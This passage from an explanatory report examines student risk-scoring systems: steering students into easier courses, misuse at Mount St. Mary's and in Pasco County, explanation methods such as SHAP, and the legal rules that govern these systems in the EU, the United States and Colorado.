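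Kennise Perry, a 21-year-old former student, thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk. She credited her success to people who gave her a second chance. In The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net*, she said of such labels, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."

None of the three says which colour the system gave them, so their accounts can't show what effect a red label had. They are evidence of how scored students see the practice. These three objected to the state judging them in advance, partly by their race, and more accurate scores would not have removed that objection.

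### Steering towards easier courses

An adviser who sees a high risk score may suggest an easier subject, as critics feared would happen with EAB's Major Explorer. In a Georgetown University summary of a report by the news organisation The Hechinger Report, Iris Palmer of New America describes how this could become a cycle. A student who could either succeed or fail gives up after hearing discouraging advice, and the data on her departure makes the next student like her look riskier.

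Defenders answer that late changes of subject are expensive. A student may spend two years on prerequisites for a nursing programme that then rejects her, and one who drops out with debts may be worse off than if she had never enrolled. According to the same summary, Georgia State has doubled its number of graduates in science and related subjects since it began using predictions. Minority students remain overrepresented in some of its less lucrative subjects, but that could be true without steering, and the MAAPS trial found no sign of it there.

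Good advice and steering can look the same to an outsider. If a student really has a 30% chance of finishing an engineering degree and a 70% chance in business, she would probably want to know. But she has reason to complain if the 30% reflects how a college treated earlier students like her, or if the adviser presents it as a final judgment.

Few studies directly measure how risk labels affect students. Townsend describes a counsellor who would not recommend her for advanced courses after her grades had fluctuated. Encouraged by Newton and her parents, she enrolled anyway and enjoyed them. The counsellor's reason was her marks, so her account shows how a student can be discouraged, but not that an algorithm caused it. Dara Shifrer and colleagues (2013) found that American students labelled as learning-disabled took less demanding high school courses than unlabelled students who performed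 similarly, but a diagnosis differs from a risk score. A college could test whether risk labels steer students into other subjects by comparing how many students change subject just past the risk threshold and just short of it.

Better evidence may come from Italy, where teachers recommend a type of high school to each 13-year-old. *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Gender Discrimination* (Carlana and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in about 368 schools. Some teachers receive a simple algorithm's recommendation of which pupils are likely to excel in the demanding scientific track. The researchers assumed when planning the trial that teachers recommend that track to 55% of high-achieving boys and only 34% of high-achieving girls, so here a prediction might widen a student's options. FBK-IRVAPP's *Track Advising* describes a second Italian trial, which gives teachers machine-learning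 forecasts based on earlier test scores. Both trials run into 2027.

### Mount St. Mary's and Pasco County

A list of students likely to fail can be used to push them out. In January 2016, the student newspaper at Mount St. Mary's University, a Catholic institution in Maryland, reported that the university's president, Simon Newman, had planned to use a questionnaire to identify new students likely to drop out. He wanted 20 to 25 of them to leave by 25 September, before the university reported its enrolment to the federal government. The questionnaire included questions about depression and money worries, and students were told there were no wrong answers.

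The aim was to raise the retention rate, the share of new students who return for a second year. If 320 of a university's 400 new students return, the rate is 80%. If the university first persuades 20 of the likely dropouts to leave before the official count, the rate becomes 320 out of 380, or 84%, even though no more students have stayed. When a professor objected, Newman said that staff should stop thinking of students as cuddly bunnies, and that "you just have to drown the bunnies."

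Staff resisted, and the deadline passed without a list. Newman dismissed two professors, including the newspaper's adviser. He offered to reinstate them after protests, and resigned at the end of February. The plan relied on a questionnaire and removed no students, so it shows a motive for misuse but not a measured harm. Any college whose reputation depends on its retention rate has the same motive.

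In November 2020 the Tampa Bay Times reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, was combining data from the schools' early warning system, such as marks and attendance, with child-welfare records and its own files. The office used simple criteria to list 420 children it thought could become criminals, and wrote in its manual of young people "destined to a life of crime". A record of having been abused could count towards a child's inclusion on the list. Nobody told the families, and the school superintendent said he had not known the data was being used this way.

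The sheriff's office said that the list helped officers based in schools to offer support. Under a separate programme, its deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people it had scored as likely offenders, including teenagers. In a 2024 lawsuit settlement, the office admitted that this programme had violated residents' constitutional rights. The reporting showed that police had used records gathered to help children as grounds for suspicion, but it did not establish that being on the school list led to home visits. In 2021 the school district restricted the officers' access to the records.

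### Safer ways to use a flag

Developers of these systems often propose hiding the label from students. The system in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) never tells students which risk group they are in, and its advisers begin by offering help, such as a support programme for a student who finds mathematics hard. This protects students' confidence, but the label can still affect what staff who see it expect of them. A school could also show the label only to the counsellor who arranges the help, and not to the teacher who marks the student's work.

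The wording of an offer matters too. *A Scarlet letter?*, a Stanford dissertation on academic probation, argues that bad news from a valued institution can threaten a student's sense of belonging there. *Academic Probation* (2020), from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario, reports that more considerate letters reduced shame and led more students to seek out an adviser. In an earlier American trial, students who received a revised letter were also less likely to have left the university a year later. But unlike students on probation, who already know that their marks are poor, a flagged student may be hearing of a problem for the first time.

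Schools can avoid the label by contacting every student. This is practical for text messages, but a counsellor would need 500 hours to spend half an hour with each of 1,000 students, compared with 50 hours for 100 flagged students. The trials of support suggest that a school could reasonably contact everyone briefly and keep the list of flagged students for help that it has to ration.

Giving teachers no information has drawbacks too, because they form expectations without it. In the Netherlands, teachers advise each child on a secondary school track and can raise their advice after seeing a standardised test score. According to *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025), these revisions improved the advice overall, and teachers made them more often for immigrant and poorer pupils. Some pupils moved up too far and had to change track later, but the harm to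 them would outweigh the gains only if it were given unreasonably heavy weight. *Instruction Time, Information, and Student Achievement* (Andersen, Guul and Humlum, 2019) reports a Danish trial that gave teachers their pupils' reading results along with extra teaching time. Teachers revised their beliefs and poorer pupils read better, though the trial can't separate the effect of the information from that of the extra teaching.

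Test scores measure what a child can do, so they can correct a low opinion of the child in a way that a forecast based partly on poverty cannot. Schools could also copy the part of the Dutch rule that lets a score raise a teacher's advice but never lower it. A college could likewise use an at-risk flag to offer a student a tutor or a grant, and forbid advisers to cite it as a reason against a course the student wants to take.

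## Secrecy, appeals and the law

Forbidding advisers to cite a flag against a student protects her only if she can find out when they do it. Critics object to the secrecy of risk scores as well as to their errors:

1. A school scores a student without telling her.
2. Nobody at the school can inspect the model.
3. If the score rests on a mistake, she cannot find it, and the staff cannot find it for her.
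4. So if the score counts against her, she has no real way to contest the decision.

Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters another girl's suspension on a student's record. The student's risk score rises, and an honours programme turns her down. To challenge the decision, she would first have to learn that the score existed, and then that it counted a suspension she never had. A student who doubts an exam mark can ask to see her paper and have someone mark it again.

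A student would find it harder to contest a predicted 30% risk of failing than a suspension put on her record by mistake, because her own result, pass or fail, can't prove the prediction wrong. She could still argue that the model is unreliable for students like her, but she would need its error rates to do so.

### Trade secrets, complicated models and untrained staff

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity, which have different remedies.

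A company may keep its model secret, as Infinite Campus does with its weights in Nevada and as the vendor did in Ontario. A court has come close to requiring disclosure. The Houston school district rated its teachers with software that compared students' test results with the results it predicted for them. The software's owner kept the code secret, so teachers who risked dismissal could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim that this denied them due process go to trial, and the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over unverifiable scores. A student would have a weaker case over a tutoring place, because American courts protect jobs more firmly.

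A model may also be too complicated to understand. A parent given the full code of a model made of hundreds of decision trees would learn little from it. A simpler model would solve this problem, and the results from Pittsburgh and Virginia suggest that a school would lose little accuracy by using one.

Staff may also lack the training to understand a system even when it is open to inspection. Wisconsin published its system's inputs and cut-off, but García Mathewson reports that educators had not received proper training in what the labels meant or how to respond. This is probably the easiest of the three problems to fix.

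### Whether staff overrule the score

Defenders of the software usually reply that it only advises and a person decides. That protects a student if the person sometimes disagrees with the software, especially when it is wrong.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The low rate could mean that the clerks agreed with the formula, but a short questionnaire seems unlikely to be right that often.

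A software fault showed child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had other information about each family to compare with the score.

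The evidence from education is similarly mixed. The admissions officers, who had whole files to read, were hardly swayed by a score, but the Greek teachers partly deferred to harsh marks from an AI. Review therefore seems to work best when reviewers have their own evidence and time to look at it. Schools could record how often staff depart from the score and what happens to those students afterwards, but few publish such records.

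### What an explanation explains

Some developers reply that their system is explainable because it lists the inputs that most affected each student's score. The dashboard that Sonkhanani and colleagues proposed does this. A common method for identifying these inputs is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who contributed unequally.

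Suppose a model uses only absences and marks, and the average student has a 20% risk of failing. For one girl, it would predict 30% if it knew only her absences, 35% if it knew only her marks, and 60% if it knew both. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each one moves the prediction:

Absences = ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (60 − 35) = 17.5 points

Marks = ½ × (35 − 20) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 22.5 points

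The two shares add up to 40 points, the gap between her 60% and the average of 20%. With 40 inputs there are far too many orders to try, so the software uses shortcuts.

The result accurately describes how the model calculated the girl's score, but it may not tell a teacher what to change. She may be missing school to look after her mother, in which case a letter about attendance won't help. A model may also rely on how often students log in to the course website, because diligent students log in more often. Making her log in every day would lower her risk score without teaching her anything. Finding out what would help her requires an experiment like the New York one on reminders.

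The lists can also misrepresent the model itself. If the school adds "lessons missed" to a model that already counts days absent, SHAP will divide the credit between them, and days absent may drop down the list even though nothing about the girl has changed. Different methods also give different lists. *Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy et al., 2022) applied five methods to the same predictions about online students and found that they identified different inputs as important.

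An explanation is more useful for finding mistakes. If it lists "one suspension" for a student who has never been suspended, she or her parents can point out the error, but only if someone shows them the explanation.

### Would disclosure let people cheat?

Whether people could game a published model, as companies and officials sometimes warn, depends on its inputs. A student can't change last year's test results or her family's income. She can change her attendance, but coming to school more is a good outcome even if she does it to game the model. Clicks on a course website are a real problem because she can click without reading.

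The argument for secrecy is stronger when scores affect funding. Nevada schools receive more money for students with low scores, so a school office that knew the model's weights might record every late arrival as an absence to lower scores. Even then, a state could publish the inputs and let independent auditors see the weights.

### Consent and reuse of records

Students rarely agree to the use of their records for prediction. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, the right to see education records and ask for corrections. But it also lets a school share records without consent with a company that does work on the school's behalf.

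Some critics want schools to ask students for consent, but this is a weak safeguard. Students depend on their college, so they can hardly refuse freely. Those who did refuse might differ from the rest, which would make the model less accurate for people like them. Consent would also be hard to get from the students whose records trained the model, because they left years ago.

In the worst cases, such as Pasco County and Mount St. Mary's, a rule that information could be used only for the purpose for which people gave it would have protected students more than a signature on an enrolment form. In 2021 the federal Education Department opened an investigation into whether Pasco County's school district had broken FERPA by sharing records with the sheriff.

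### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but people can usually still demand human review, give their views and contest the result.

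The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply only to those based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. In 2020 Ofqual told Britain's data protection regulator that its grading model involved no automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Yet no teacher could change a grade once the model had set it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a college that nearly always followed a vendor's score in admissions. Britain has since loosened its own version of the rule.

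In February 2025 the same court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to an automated decision. The case concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

Regulators have seldom applied these rules to predicted grades. Norway's data protection authority came closest in August 2020, when it told the International Baccalaureate that it intended to order a correction of that summer's grades. The authority considered the grades inaccurate personal data because they did not reflect what each student had achieved.

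### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, it lists four such uses: deciding admission or assigning students to institutions or programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a student should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret these uses with examples.

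| Use | High-risk, in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for admission | Yes |
| Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Recommending a beginner or an advanced class to teachers | Yes |
| Assessing family finances to decide who gets a scholarship | Yes |
| Tracking students' progress and giving teachers insights | No |
| Suggesting courses to students, based on their own interests | No |
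| Studying trends across many students | No |

The class recommendation is high-risk even though teachers can override it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory or narrow work, but never those that profile people, as a student risk score does.

A dropout warning that leads to tutoring is most like progress tracking, so the list probably wouldn't cover it. If a college used the same score to choose its honours students, the list probably would. Nevada's use of a score to distribute money fits none of the four entries, although millions of dollars depend on it. England's 2020 grades were an evaluation of learning, but the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their results. People wrote Ofqual's formula by hand, so a similar model might fall outside the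 Act altogether. The list therefore matches the stakes for individual students fairly well, but it gives little protection against a bad formula that isn't AI.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and write instructions that let schools interpret the scores. Schools must assign trained staff to oversee the system and tell students that it is used in decisions about them. Public schools must also assess the system's effect on people's rights before first using it.

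None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them for education to 2 December 2027. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a model every year, as Wisconsin did, would count as a significant change.

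The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person made the final decision. The amendment postponed the rules that define such systems but not the right itself, so students probably can't use this right before December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

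One change in the same regulation helps critics. It now lets institutions that use high-risk systems, and not only the developers, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A college could therefore check its vendor's scores by ethnic group.

### American civil-rights law

American schools that take federal money may not discriminate by race, sex or disability. A model could break these rules by treating students differently by race, as a model with race as an input does, or by affecting groups unequally.

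Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes the first kind of argument about Wisconsin. A government that uses race must show that the use is "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". According to García Mathewson, Woelfel argues that preventing dropouts is such an interest, but not if the system failed to prevent them. The Wisconsin study doesn't prove that the system failed, but the state would have to justify using race, and such an imprecise estimate is weak support. The state withdrew the scores without a court ruling on the question.

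Unequal results are harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under the regulations that forbid unintended racial disparities, which leaves enforcement to the government. In November 2024 the Education Department's civil-rights office published guidance with examples of school uses of AI that could prompt an investigation. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give such disparity cases low priority. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, still cited the guidance in June 2026, but it never had the force of law. The department is unlikely to act on it over unequal error rates. A college probably runs a greater legal risk by including race in its model than by using a model that makes more mistakes about Black students.

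### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required users of AI to take steps against discrimination in decisions about education, jobs and housing. A company challenged it, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). In May the state replaced it. The new law dropped some of the original's duties, including impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

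The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software whose scores or predictions materially influence a decision about access to education, whether or not the software uses machine learning. An institution must give notice that it uses such software. If the decision goes against a student, the institution must explain the software's role within 30 days and tell her how to find out what kinds of data the software used. She can ask for corrections to her data and for a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

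This would let the student with the wrong suspension have it removed and ask for a new decision. But the law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", and it requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The institution may withhold trade secrets but must tell the student when it does. Schools may use their existing FERPA procedures.

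The law excludes "student support processes" that do not materially influence a decision about access, so most dropout warnings will probably fall outside it, as they do in Europe. A student whom the model failed to flag is in an even weaker position, because she could argue that her score led the school to deny her a tutoring place only if she knew that the school had ranked her.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in 2026–27, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time. Students keep their existing right to sue for discrimination.

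Other states have narrower rules. Oklahoma bars AI tools from being the primary basis for a grade, promotion or retention decision, according to *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026). The word "primary" still allows a teacher to look at the score first and agree with it.

### What schools can demand when they buy

A school that buys software can set conditions long before any of these laws apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) accepts that AI may help educators find students who need academic support, provided that it informs decisions and does not make them. It makes six proposals:

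- Statewide rules for buying AI.
- Impact assessments for high-risk systems.
- A ban or strict limits on predictive policing and police-derived data in schools.
- Continued monitoring of how systems perform, with a plan for when they fail.
- State programmes that give districts technical help and hold vendors to account.
- Training for superintendents and other senior staff.

The first and fifth are the most useful for risk scores because, according to the memo, many districts can't evaluate a vendor's claims or negotiate a protective contract. Milwaukee could not get details of some of its model's inputs, and a state buying for hundreds of districts would have more power to insist on them. The state could require the vendor to disclose every input and the target outcome, test the model on the state's own past students, and report its errors by group alongside those of a simple attendance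 rule. It could also require that schools keep each year's scores to compare with students' actual outcomes, and that parents can see their child's scores.

Shauna Knox, a former Education Department official, wants AI tools tested for bias before any purchase. An evaluator would submit pieces of student work that differ only in the names and signs of the writer's background, then compare the results. This test suits software that marks essays, but it would reveal little about a dropout model that uses attendance records and no names. To test that kind of model, a school needs past scores and results.

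### Whether the rules cost students help

Critics of regulation argue that it will deprive students of support. A small college without a lawyer might drop its warning system rather than document it, and students who would have received a call from an adviser would not get one. Similar worries about cost were behind both the European delay and Colorado's retreat. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the state acted after complaints from industry and the federal government.

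The drawback is real, but the argument concerns uses such as a warning that leads only to a phone call, which both laws mostly don't cover. The laws affect admissions and placement more, where a mistake does a student more harm. The argument also assumes that the warnings help, which few vendors have shown.

A letter telling a student that software predicts she will fail could discourage her. A school can avoid most of this harm by telling every family that it uses a risk score and what goes into it, and by showing individual scores only to those who ask, with an adviser present.

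Wisconsin could measure how withdrawing its early-warning scores in 2023 affected students. Those who entered ninth grade in 2024 are due to graduate in 2028. If the scores had been helping, graduation rates should fall in districts that used to consult them every year, relative to similar districts that never used them.
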